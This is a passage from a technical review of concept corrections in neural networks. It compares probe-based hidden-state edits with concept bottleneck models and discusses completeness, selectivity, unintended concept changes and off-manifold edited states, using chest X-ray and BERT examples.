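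The improved Brier scores may still be poor. For a yes-or-no target, a model that always answers 50% has an average squared error of 0.25, which is better than 0.285 or 0.314. The original 1950 definition adds up the errors for both answers, so the same model would score 0.5. But that version doesn't fit the artificial data, where 0.285 would be too good for a network with an AUROC of only 0.695. On CIFAR-10, a model that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% would score 0.90, about the same as the fine-tuned network. It is safer to use the scores to rank the methods roughly than to conclude from them that any method is well calibrated.

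### Later comparisons

No independent group appears to have repeated these experiments. The closest follow-up is *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, which shares three authors with the original paper. It compares several kinds of CBM on the bird photographs but includes no edited black-box network. Xiong and colleagues change black-box networks but don't test corrections to single images.

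*SL-CBM* gives some outside support for one of the secondary findings, that post hoc CBMs can respond badly to corrections. It tested models with up to 110 corrections per bird photograph, chosen at random or by various rankings. The post hoc CBM and another rival method lost accuracy, and only the paper's own model improved. The paper suggests that corrections can do harm when a model has not learned the concepts faithfully. This is a worse result for post hoc CBMs than in the bird tests of Laguna and colleagues, where the post hoc CBM only responded less well than the fine-tuned network, but the two post hoc models may have been built differently.

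The evidence for the central claim, that a fine-tuned black-box network can respond to corrections at least as well as a CBM, therefore comes from one group's experiments. They cover a good range of data and networks, and the code is public, so another group could repeat them with modest resources. The most useful addition would be a test on a real dataset in which people labeled the concepts image by image and the concepts don't fully determine the target.

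## Unintended changes to concepts that were not edited

Laguna and colleagues measured whether corrections improved predictions, which can't show whether correcting one concept also changed others. If adding edema to a hidden state also adds an enlarged heart, a network that predicts "any finding" will still give the right answer, but a network that predicts who needs a heart scan may give the wrong one.

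### How one edit changes two readings

Suppose the earlier probe, with weights (3, 4) and a constant of 0, detects edema, and another probe, with weights (4, 3), detects an enlarged heart. For the hidden state (−1, 0), the edema score is −3 and the heart score is −4, so both probes give "absent".

The doctor marks edema as present, and the developer has chosen a target score of 2. The shortest edit moves the hidden state to (−0.4, 0.8). The heart score there is 4 × (−0.4) + 3 × 0.8 = 0.8. The probability of edema rises from 5% to 88%, as intended, but the probability of an enlarged heart also rises, from 2% to 69%. The edit has changed the heart reading from absent to present, although the doctor said nothing about the heart.

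If w₁ holds the weights of the edema probe and w₂ those of the heart probe, an edit that raises the edema score by r raises the heart score by

r (w₁·w₂) / |w₁|²

In the example, this is 5 × 24/25 = 4.8. It is zero only when the two sets of weights are at right angles.

The edit that reaches the same edema score and keeps the heart score at −4 is (−2.14, 2.86). Its length is 3.57 instead of 1, which makes it more likely to produce a hidden state that no real X-ray would give.

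These figures measure only the two probes' outputs. The heart probe may respond partly to edema. If so, its output would rise even if the edit did not change the network's information about the heart. Testing whether that information changed requires a method that doesn't share the probes' faults.

### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Canby and colleagues designed such a check. For each concept, they train a *validation probe* separately from the editing probe and use it only to read the hidden state before and after the edit. For a concept coded 0 or 1, their measures reduce to three formulas.

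*Completeness* is how fully the edit gives the target concept its intended value. If p′ is the probability that the validation probe gives to that value after the edit, then

C = p′

*Selectivity* is how little the edit changes a concept that it was not meant to change. If the validation probe for that concept gives "present" a probability of r before the edit and r′ after it, then

S = 1 − |r′ − r| / max(r, 1 − r)

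The denominator is the largest change possible from r, so S runs from 0 to 1.

*Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two:

R = 2CS / (C + S)

Suppose that the validation probes in the example happen to have the same weights as the original ones. The scores are then:

| Edit | Length | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Shortest | 1 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
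| Heart score held at −4 | 3.57 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The first row shows why Canby and colleagues chose the harmonic mean. Doing nothing is perfectly selective, so an ordinary average would give it a score of 0.52, close to what the shortest edit gets. Its reliability, which is the harmonic mean, is 0.09.

When there are several other concepts, Canby and colleagues average their selectivity scores, which can hide a serious fault. If an edema edit leaves 11 of the 12 other X-ray concepts untouched and completely reverses the twelfth, the average is still 0.92. A developer should therefore list the scores for each pair of concepts and look at the lowest.

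### Why the validation probe needs its own data

The probe that guided an edit can't be used to check it, because the edit was designed to produce the right reading from that probe. A new probe trained on the same examples is little better. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes run a considerable risk of picking up spurious correlations because hidden states have so many dimensions. Two probes trained on the same examples can pick up the same correlations, but this is much less likely if they are trained on different examples.

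Training the validation probe on separate data doesn't help when a correlation holds in every sample. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that works by detecting how common a word is. If edema and an enlarged heart occur together in every hospital, a validation probe trained on new X-rays will learn the same shortcut.

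This would distort both scores. Suppose that one number in the hidden state tracks edema, another tracks heart enlargement, and both validation probes have weights of (1, 1) because they were trained on correlated data. An edit of (1, 0) adds only edema, but it also raises the heart probe's score by 1, so it looks unselective. An edit of (0, 1) adds only an enlarged heart, but it raises the edema probe's score by 1, so it looks partly complete.

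Canby and colleagues therefore made the concepts independent in the data for the validation probes. They left the correlations in the data for the probes that make the edits, because developers can't always remove them. The scores therefore include any harm those correlations cause.

The form of the validation probe matters less. Canby and colleagues mainly used probes with hidden layers, which were the most accurate, and found the same main trends with linear probes. But AlterRep, which edits along linear directions, had a lower selectivity score when the validation probes were also linear. Linear methods for deleting a concept also appeared to remove more of it when tested with a linear probe, which can't detect traces stored in a nonlinear form.

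### Six ways to edit BERT

Canby and colleagues applied these measures to BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". BERT fills the blank with "locks" or "lock", and only the number of the subject, "boy", should affect which one it picks. A good edit changes "boy" from singular to plural in the hidden state and leaves "keys" as it was.

The sentences came from a Wikipedia collection of more than a million. Canby and colleagues used 40% to train the validation probes, another 40% to train the probes for editing, and 20%, about 305,000 sentences, for testing. Only about 50,000 of the test sentences have a second noun like "keys", so the selectivity scores are based on about a sixth of the test set.

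The comparison covered three kinds of edit. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack change the hidden state by following the gradient of a probe with hidden layers, within a fixed radius. AlterRep moves the hidden state along several linear directions. INLP and RLACE delete the concept instead of giving it a new value. INLP removes one linear direction after another, while RLACE searches for a small set of directions whose removal leaves a linear classifier no better than chance at predicting the concept. An INLP or RLACE edit is complete when the validation probe gives singular and plural equal probabilities.

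In the final layer, each method scored as follows at its most reliable strength:

| Method | Effect on the concept | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Sets it, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Sets it, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Sets it, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Sets it, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Deletes it, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
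| RLACE | Deletes it, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

A selectivity of 0.40 means that FGSM moved the reading for "keys" by an average of 60% of the largest possible change. Even AlterRep moved it by 28%.

The selectivity scores are less certain than the completeness scores. The validation probe for the subject was almost always right, but the one for the second noun was right only 88.4% of the time. Always answering "singular" would do nearly as well, since 81.5% of those nouns are singular. Some of the changes in the probe's readings may therefore have little to do with the noun.

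AlterRep and INLP used the same classifiers in this test, so their scores must differ because of how each method uses them. Canby and colleagues point out that an English sentence can have a plural subject ("the boys with the keys") but not a subject without any number. After a deletion, the validation probes therefore read a hidden state that matches no possible input. The test thus favors concept corrections, which always set a value. INLP may also be a poor representative of deletion methods. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) found that mean projection and LEACE remove information in a more targeted way than INLP.

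#### Stronger edits

All six methods trade completeness against selectivity, and once the edits passed a certain strength, reliability stopped rising or fell.

Without edits, BERT chose the right verb 98.62% of the time. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack lowered this accuracy the most at radii larger than the most reliable one. At those radii, they changed the subject's number almost completely but disturbed the other noun much more.

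Tuning λ for the largest effect on the prediction could lead to the same mistake in the search by Laguna and colleagues. It is safer to choose the strength with validation probes and measure the effect on the prediction afterwards.

#### Earlier layers and other models

The ranking in BERT's final layer does not hold in every layer. The three nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, while AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. PGD and FGSM achieved the highest reliability overall, in layer 4.

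Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may store the subject's grammatical number more linearly near the output, in which case a linear edit is enough and a more flexible one does extra damage.

In the version published in December 2025, Canby and colleagues add GPT-2 and three Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, and conclude that nonlinear edits are almost always more reliable than linear ones. AlterRep's lead in BERT's last layers therefore looks like an exception. This agrees with the image experiments, where corrections improved predictions more when the probe had a hidden layer. But the image experiments did not measure selectivity, and the language experiments involve only two concepts, each with two values. Nobody seems to have published these scores for an image network with dozens of related concepts.

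An accurate probe doesn't guarantee a selective edit either. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* reports that in BAGEL, another model that handles both text and images, full probes were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer. Yet edits in layers 21 to 26 had no selective effect, whether along one direction or several. In Chameleon-7B, whose probes were about as accurate, an edit along one direction worked.

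### Editing through the model's own output

A probe draws its own boundary through the hidden states, and the network may not use the concept in the same way. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, avoid this problem by making edits without a probe. Their method, HDMI, needs two words instead: the one that a language model currently prefers and the one that it should prefer. To make the subject plural in "The key ___ on the table", these are "is" and "are". HDMI then moves the hidden state in the direction that most increases

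score of "are" − score of "is"

In the final layer, each word's score is a weighted sum of the hidden state plus a constant, so the best direction at every step is the weights for "are" minus the weights for "is". Khorasani and colleagues took 30 steps of size 1, which amounts to adding 30 times this difference.

Raising the score of "are" alone is less effective, because the scores of words with similar weights rise together. If the weights for "is" were twice those for "are", raising the score of "are" by one point would raise the score of "is" by two. In a test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, leaving out the subtraction lowered completeness from 0.94 to 0.74 and left selectivity at 0.81.

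Khorasani and colleagues used the same collection of sentences as Canby and colleagues, and trained validation probes in the same way. The results for two language models were:

| Model | Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
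| Pythia-70M | HDMI | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-70M | AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Pythia-70M | FGSM | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

HDMI's lead over AlterRep comes from selectivity. Its lead over FGSM is harder to judge. Khorasani and colleagues tried only three radii for FGSM (0.5, 1 and 10), while Canby and colleagues tried 29 and found that 0.112 worked best for BERT's final layer. The best radius depends on the scale of a model's hidden states, so 0.112 might not suit Llama, but a finer search could have reduced HDMI's lead.

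HDMI was also tested on CausalGym, a set of grammatical tasks made of sentence pairs that differ in a single feature, such as "John walked because" and "Jane walked because". Many methods had perfect selectivity there, but the concept meant to stay unchanged was the type of the most recent preposition, and neither of these sentences has a preposition. On the task they come from, all four methods had a selectivity of exactly 1 on both models, probably because the validation probe had nothing to distinguish. HDMI did worse on some tasks about displaced words, such as a "who" far from its verb. On one of them, HDMI's selectivity on Llama was 0.47, while FGSM's was 1.00 and its completeness was nearly as high as HDMI's.

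HDMI can't replace a concept correction, because the user has to name the output she wants. A doctor who has spotted edema would have to ask for "finding" instead of "no finding", and a person looking at the bear would have to ask for "grizzly bear" instead of "otter". Anyone who can do that doesn't need the network's prediction. The concept search by Abid and colleagues has the same limitation.

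HDMI's direction can still help a developer who has labeled images. If she cuts the network just before its last layer, she can compare each concept's direction with the difference between the weights of two classes. An edit along a direction at right angles to that difference can't change which of the two classes scores higher, however complete the edit is.

### When another concept should change

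Selectivity counts every change to another concept as a fault. This is fair for BERT's sentences, where grammar allows "boy" and "keys" to be singular or plural independently, but many concepts are not independent.

Khorasani and colleagues give an example from a version of HDMI that also adjusts the words before an edit. The goal was to change "was" to "were" in "Today, he was upset and left the room," and the model produced "Today, we were upset and left the room." The requested edit did not include a new pronoun, but "he were" would have been ungrammatical.

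They also show an edit that missed a necessary change. In a sentence about a boy who took "his own bag", they asked for "her". The model wrote that the boy took "her own bag" and began the next sentence with "She". The text no longer made sense because the edit changed the pronouns but not "the boy".

Chest findings are linked in similar ways. Edema usually shows up on an X-ray as an opacity in the lungs, so the opacity reading should rise with edema; a hidden state with edema and clear lungs would be contradictory. An enlarged heart often accompanies edema, so its reading should rise only somewhat, and not at all if the doctor has checked the heart. A fracture has no connection with edema, so any real change in its reading is damage.

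### Telling damage from legitimate change

A developer can estimate how much a related concept should change and compare this with how much the edit actually changes it. For example, she could do this for edema and the heart.

1. *Estimate the expected reading.* Take held-out X-rays that the editing probe reads as "no edema", since these are the ones a doctor might correct. Among those with similar heart readings, find how often the heart is enlarged when edema is in fact present. If there are too few such images, fit a small model that predicts the heart label from the heart reading and the true edema label.
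2. *Make the correction.* Edit the X-rays whose edema the probe missed, and read the heart with its validation probe before and after.
3. *Run the controls.* Repeat the readings with three of the controls from Liu and Chen: no edit, a random edit of equal length, and an edit of that length for the wrong concept, such as a fracture.
4. *Hold the other concept at its expected value.* Repeat the correction with a target score for the heart that matches step 1, and see whether the network's prediction improves as much as before. If the improvement disappears, the original correction was working largely through the heart.

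Suppose that the validation probe gives an enlarged heart an average probability of 0.30 before the edit, and that the heart is actually enlarged in 40% of the X-rays with missed edema. The edema edit raises the reading to 0.75, while a random edit raises it to 0.31 and a fracture edit to 0.32. Of the 0.45 rise from the edema edit, about 0.10 is legitimate because it brings the reading up to the true rate, and the other 0.35 is damage. Since the random and fracture edits hardly change the reading, the rise comes from the edema edit's direction rather than its length.

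The selectivity formula can take this into account if the developer measures the change from the expected reading e instead of from r:

S′ = 1 − |r′ − e| / max(e, 1 − e)

With r = 0.30 and e = 0.40, the two versions rank edits differently:

| Heart reading after the edit | Selectivity | Adjusted selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.40 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

An edit does better on the ordinary score if it leaves the heart reading unchanged, and better on the adjusted score if it raises the reading by the right amount. The edit to 0.75 does poorly on both.

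The remedy depends on the cause. If only the edema edit moves the heart reading too far, the developer can balance the probe's training data, try the mean difference as the direction, or set the heart score herself. If random edits of the same length move it just as far, the hidden state is sensitive to any disturbance, and she needs a shorter edit or another layer. If the heart reading stays at 0.30, she can raise its target score to match the expected 0.40, or have the interface show the doctor a question about the heart.

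Fine-tuning g doesn't change the lower part of the network, the probe or the search, so the edits and their scores stay the same and the damage remains. If g has learned to decode the edits, it may even depend on their side effects, and holding the heart score fixed later would remove part of the signal it was trained on. The developer should therefore decide which concepts to hold fixed before fine-tuning.

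All of these checks cover only labeled concepts. If an edit changes the apparent brightness of the X-ray or the apparent age of the patient, and neither is labeled, every selectivity score can be perfect even though the hidden state has changed in a way that affects the prediction.

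## Edited hidden states unlike any the network produces

The hidden states a network produces from real inputs occupy a region called the *manifold*, which is often thin and curved. If an edit shifts an unmeasured property, such as brightness, far enough, the resulting hidden state is *off-manifold*, meaning it is unlike those produced from real inputs.

### Why the prediction there says little about the concept

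In an earlier example, a hidden state held z1 = c + n and z2 = n, where c is 1 for edema and n is the image's brightness. The shortest edit that adds edema is (0.5, −0.5), which also lowers the brightness by 0.5. Suppose brightness averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The edit then changes the state for an X-ray of average brightness without edema into the state for an X-ray with edema that is five standard deviations darker than average. If brightness follows a normal distribution, fewer than one X-ray in three million is that dark.

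The probe still gives the requested reading, because its linear score extends to regions where it had no training examples. The upper part of the network, g, had no examples there either. Two versions of g could both output "finding" when z1 − z2 is above 0.5, except that the second outputs "no finding" whenever z2 is below −0.4. They agree on practically every real X-ray, so the training data doesn't favor either, but they give opposite answers on the edited state. Whether the correction changes the prediction then depends on which version training happened to produce, so it isn't evidence about how the network uses edema.

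### A look at two principal components

Laguna and colleagues checked for this problem on one batch of their artificial data. They plotted the hidden states before and after editing along the first two principal components, the directions in which the states vary most. The edited states mostly stayed close to the originals with λ = 0.2, but many lay visibly outside the cloud of original states with λ = 0.4.

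Their main experiments used λ = 0.8, twice the value at which the shift became visible. They advise tuning λ if the edited states need to be plausible. But higher values also made corrections to untuned networks more effective, so a developer who tunes λ for predictions alone will tend to choose edits that create states unlike those the network naturally produces. The same result shows that g's outputs on unfamiliar states can be useful, though they lack the support that training gives to its outputs on real ones.

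The plot can also miss a shift, because the hidden states in this experiment have 256 numbers and two components show only two combinations of them. In the brightness example, if half of the X-rays show edema, the first principal component runs almost entirely along z1, and the edited state sits very near the center of the data on that axis. Only the second component shows the shift. A small step is most unusual in the directions where natural states vary least, and a plot of the top components leaves those directions out.

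### Three kinds of intervention that leave the natural states

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, examined how common the problem is. They call an edited state *divergent* if it falls outside the set of natural states for the class it is supposed to represent.

They first prove that it is hard to keep simple edits from producing hidden states unlike the network's own. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centered at (0, 0). Taking the first number from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and so outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes guarantees that combining values from natural states in this way gives another natural state.

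They then measured three methods that researchers use on language models:

- *Mean-difference patching* adds the mean difference to the hidden state.
- A *sparse autoencoder* rebuilds a hidden state from a limited number of active features, and the rebuilt version replaces the original.
- *Boundless DAS* learns a transformation of the hidden state that gathers a chosen variable into one block of numbers, then copies that block from one input's state into another's.

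Grant and colleagues compared the edited states with the natural states that each was meant to resemble. They used the *earth mover's distance*, which is the smallest average distance that points in one set must move to match the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural states. They also measured each edited state's distance to the nearest natural state and to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural states, and estimated the density of natural states at that point.

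Mean-difference patching changed the model's behavior very accurately, yet the hidden states it produced still diverged from those the network normally produces. In concept corrections, switching from the probe's weights to the mean difference can therefore make an edit more natural without making it natural enough. A high success rate doesn't show that the edited states are natural either.

### When divergence is harmless and when it isn't

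Grant and colleagues call a divergence v harmless to the overall computation if adding it makes no difference to the output. For a set Z of hidden states, the harmless changes are

N(g, Z) = {v : g(z + v) = g(z) for every z in Z}

They call this the *behavioral null-space*. In the brightness example, a real X-ray with edema and average brightness gives (1, 0), while the edited state is (0.5, −0.5), a divergence of (−0.5, −0.5). The divergence is harmless if g uses only z1 − z2, because the two changes cancel, but they don't cancel if g uses z1 alone.

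A divergence is *pernicious* if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that stays inactive for natural states but affects the output after the edit. Grant and colleagues show how this happens in a small network with three units. Each unit outputs a weighted sum of the hidden state, or 0 if that sum is negative. The network outputs "A" if the units' outputs add up to more than 0. To turn B states into A states, they add the mean difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

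| Hidden state | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to "A", but the first does so entirely through unit 3, which no natural state activates. When Grant and colleagues move this edited state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, the activity in unit 3 disappears and so does the answer "A". They take this as confirmation that the divergence caused the change. However, the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the exact average of the two natural A states. The network doesn't classify this average as A, so averages of natural states can be unnatural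 too.

An edit that produces the right answer by an unusual route can still cause what Grant and colleagues call a *dormant behavioral change*, an effect that stays invisible in some contexts and appears in others. They extend the network with a third answer, "C", and a number that describes the context. After the first edit, the network answers "A" until the context number passes 0.75, then switches to "C". With natural states, the number would have to exceed 1.25 for the network to switch. A correction for edema could similarly work on most patients and fail on those with a pacemaker. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence outside the null-space and testing edits in varied contexts.

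They also describe a practical test for harmlessness. For an edema correction, it would work like this:

1. Find the natural states with edema that lie nearest to the edited state, and fit a flat surface through them.
2. Project the edited state onto that surface. The difference between the edited state and its projection is v.
3. Add v to many other natural states. If g's output never changes by more than a small tolerance, treat the divergence as harmless.

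The test is approximate, and it can miss a dormant change if the states in the last step don't include the context that triggers it.

### Training edits to resemble natural states

The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose is an extra loss for methods such as DAS that learn how to edit. For each edit, they average the natural states that already have the values the edited state should have. If the edited state is ẑ and this average is m, the *counterfactual latent loss* is

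½|ẑ − m|² − ½ cos(ẑ, m)

This loss is smallest when ẑ lies close to m and points in the same direction. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving the loss a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance without making the edits less accurate.

They then tried a version of the loss that applies only to the parts of the state holding the edited variables, using artificial data with ten classes and two relevant features. Training on behavior alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.032 and an accuracy of 99.7%, while training on the new loss alone gave 0.007 and 99.9%. The difference mattered more when they learned the edits on one group of classes and tested them on another. Across 30 training runs, the distance during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes, and larger distances went with lower accuracy.

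This is good evidence that divergence predicts poor transfer, but only in a very simple setting. Grant and colleagues point out that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway, and that the loss suppresses both harmless and pernicious divergence.

A developer could add the same loss to the search for a concept correction, but matching natural states are harder to find there. Thirteen yes-or-no findings have 8,192 possible combinations, more than the roughly 5,400 labeled X-rays, so she would have to match on only the corrected finding and a few related ones.

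### Detecting unfamiliar states

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a state lies from the average, counted in standard deviations and allowing for correlations. If μ is the average natural state and Σ is the covariance matrix, it is

√((z' − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z' − μ))

In the brightness example, the edited state and a real X-ray with edema and average brightness are both 0.5 from the average in ordinary distance. The real X-ray's Mahalanobis distance is 1.0, while the edited state's is 5.1. Estimating μ and Σ requires no concept labels, so the developer can use any X-rays she has.

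Most evidence on this measure comes from tests on unfamiliar inputs rather than edited states, and the results are mixed. In *MahaVar* (2026), the AUROC for telling unfamiliar photographs from familiar ones ranged from 0.71 to 0.96 across five collections. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found that the measure beat comparable detectors on three kinds of distortion in brain recordings but did worse than chance when a filter had removed the slow waves. A low distance is therefore only weak evidence that an edited state resembles those the network produces.

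A *nearest-neighbor* score requires no assumption about the overall shape of the data. *Mitigating Manifold Departure* (2026) uses one for models that handle text and images. It averages the distance from a state to its k nearest neighbors in a bank of natural states, then flags the state if this average exceeds a chosen quantile of natural states' scores. A threshold at the 95th percentile would also flag 5% of natural states, so the developer should check how far the share of edited states flagged exceeds 5%. The bank must leave out the original state z, because the search keeps the edited state z' close to z by design.

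She can also train a classifier to separate edited states from natural ones and score it on held-out patients. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier can't distinguish them. The natural states in this test should have the same concept values as the edited ones, or the classifier could succeed by detecting edema.

A classifier can detect a problem that the two distance scores miss. With the earlier edema probe and λ = 0.8, whenever correcting only edema to "present" moves the hidden state, the edited state has a reading of exactly 0.75. That reading is normal for a single state, but it is strange for a thousand states to all share it.

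To test whether g's answer is arbitrary, which none of these scores shows, the developer can freeze h and retrain g from several random starting points. If the copies agree on natural X-rays but disagree on the edited hidden states, the training data doesn't determine the answer for those states. Agreement on the edited states is less conclusive, because all the copies share an architecture and may extrapolate in the same way.

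### Keeping edits close to the data

Lowering λ is the simplest remedy, but it weakens the correction. The direction of the edit also matters. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models output quality as falling with distance from the manifold of hidden states the network normally produces, so quality falls slowly when the edit runs parallel to the manifold. Keeping other concepts fixed can make the edit several times longer, so a developer may have to let some of them change to keep the hidden state plausible.

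#### Measuring distance by density

The search can use the covariance matrix Σ to measure distance. If d is the Mahalanobis length of the step from z to z', the best edit for a linear probe runs along Σw instead of w. In the brightness example, Σw points along (1, 0), which is the change that real edema makes. This step has a Euclidean length of 1, compared with 0.71 for the step along w, but it doesn't change the brightness. For a given change in score, the covariance formula for the writing direction gives the same edit, so both have the same weakness if edema and brightness are correlated.

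A *density penalty* instead penalizes the distance between z' and the average natural state. It should apply only beyond a threshold, such as the 95th percentile of natural states' distances from that average. Otherwise it would pull the edited state of a patient with unusual but real anatomy toward the average.

After adding such a penalty, the developer needs a different measure to check the result. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) shows why with images that were altered heavily without changing the classifier's label. Mahalanobis distance detected all of them, while scores based on the classifier's output detected none. But when the attack included a tiny penalty on Mahalanobis distance, that measure's detection rate fell to 0%, and the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

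Some penalties based on covariance don't keep edits natural. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) penalizes movement in directions where hidden states vary a lot, to protect the features the model uses most. This favors directions with little natural variation, where a step of a given length is most unusual. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes other methods, which keep the hidden state's original length. This prevents the huge states that a search with cosine distance can produce, but a state of normal length can still be abnormal in other ways.

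#### Repairing the state with a generative model

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on one billion hidden states from language models. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic examples. To repair an edited state, they mixed it with an equal share of noise, which the model then removed in 20 steps.

They compared generated and real states using the Fréchet distance, which is lower when two sets have similar averages and spreads. For a 1-billion-parameter language model, their best diffusion model scored 0.53, against 1.99 for states rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder and 0.22 for two sets of real states. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 5.93, 6.91 and 2.60, so the generated states matched real ones less closely.

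The repair allowed stronger steering of text at the same level of fluency, both when adding features from a sparse autoencoder and when eliciting personality traits. In the tests on positive sentiment, it helped most when the added vector was at least as long as an average hidden state. Most concept corrections should be much shorter than that, so they may gain less from it.

The repair can also undo a correction. If X-rays like this one rarely show edema, a model of typical states may remove the edema the doctor just added, or change details specific to the patient. The developer should therefore read the concepts again with validation probes after the repair. Passing even unedited states through the process raised the larger language model's prediction loss by 0.05. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high diffusion loss could flag unusual states, but leave this for future work.

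#### Following a curved path

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) edit hidden states along a curve instead of the usual straight line. When Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", its average hidden states for the seven days form a ring. A straight edit from Tuesday to Friday crosses the middle of the ring, where the model's hidden states do not naturally fall, so they fit a smooth curve through the averages and move the hidden state along it.

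They measured how far the model's outputs strayed from its natural outputs along each path:

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the curved path was 2.8 times better. The same pattern appeared in a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Halfway along the straight path, the predicted frames showed a car that was blurred or in an unclear position, while along the curved path the car moved smoothly up the hill.

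But both paths begin and end at the same averages, so these figures describe only what happens in between. For a concept coded 0 or 1, a complete edit needs only the endpoint. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) preserves more of the original state by adding to it the difference between the target point on the curve and the average for the original day. With only two values, a complete edit of this kind is the same mean-difference edit that Grant and colleagues found to diverge. A curve could help with graded concepts, such as the severity of edema, or with edits that stop partway, as the search by Laguna and colleagues does. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the curved surface without labels, which would suit a hospital that has many X-rays but few annotations.

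### Fine-tuning makes some edited states familiar

Fine-tuning for intervenability trains g on thousands of edited states paired with the correct answers. These states may still be unlike any that a real X-ray produces, but training now directly shapes g's predictions on such states. This could partly explain why the fine-tuned networks respond so well at λ = 0.8.

Training on edited states prepares g only for similar edits, made with the same probe, λ and way of choosing concepts. A higher λ moves the states further, and a new probe moves them in another direction. The training edits also never included a wrong correction, so if a doctor mistakenly adds edema to a clear X-ray, g may receive a kind of state that was absent from its training. The probe isn't retrained, so its output for an edited state is still an extrapolation.

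The intervention curves of Laguna and colleagues test part of this, since they vary the number of corrected concepts. But they compared values of λ only on untuned networks. A fuller test would fine-tune g under the usual settings, then correct the same held-out X-rays under different ones:

| Setting | During fine-tuning | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.8 | 0.2, 0.4, 1.6 and 3.2 |
| Probe | One linear probe | A linear probe trained on other images, and one with a hidden layer |
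| Corrections | A random half | One or two, or the most uncertain first |

For each edit, the developer records how much the loss falls in the fine-tuned network and in the original, and how far the edited state lies from its nearest neighbors among the fine-tuning edits. She compares only edits that reach similar readings on a validation probe, because a low λ also makes the correction weaker. If g has only learned to handle states like those it was fine-tuned on, the fine-tuned network's advantage should shrink with distance. If the advantage holds at every distance, g has learned something about the concept that doesn't depend on how the edit was made.

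She can also fine-tune a second copy of g, choosing λ, the probe and the number of corrections at random for each batch and holding out one probe and one value of λ for the test. If this copy does better than the first on settings that neither has seen, the first did worse because its training edits varied too little. The mixed training would then be the better choice for a network that doctors will correct in ways the developer can't predict.

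## Whether edits can be as dependable as a true bottleneck

An edit can make the probe read the corrected value, leave the other concepts unchanged and produce a plausible hidden state, yet still not change the prediction. The upper part of the network, g, also receives everything in the hidden state that the edit didn't change, and this information may counteract the correction. In a CBM, g receives only the concept values. This is the main reason to trust a CBM's corrections more, though it provides only part of what a doctor needs.

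She needs four properties, which a developer can test separately:

- *Response.* The prediction changes when a correction ought to change it.
- *Exclusivity.* Once she has set the concepts, nothing else about the input affects the prediction.
- *Range.* Corrections also work when the value is unusual for such an input, or false.
- *Transfer.* Corrections still work on inputs unlike those in the training data.

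### What the structure of a CBM guarantees

If a doctor sets all 13 findings in a CBM, the prediction is g(c'), which doesn't depend on the X-ray x. Two patients with the same findings get the same prediction, however different their X-rays look. This is exclusivity, and it implies transfer, because a blurred image from an unfamiliar machine can't affect the prediction either. The developer can also check g in advance on all 8,192 combinations of findings.

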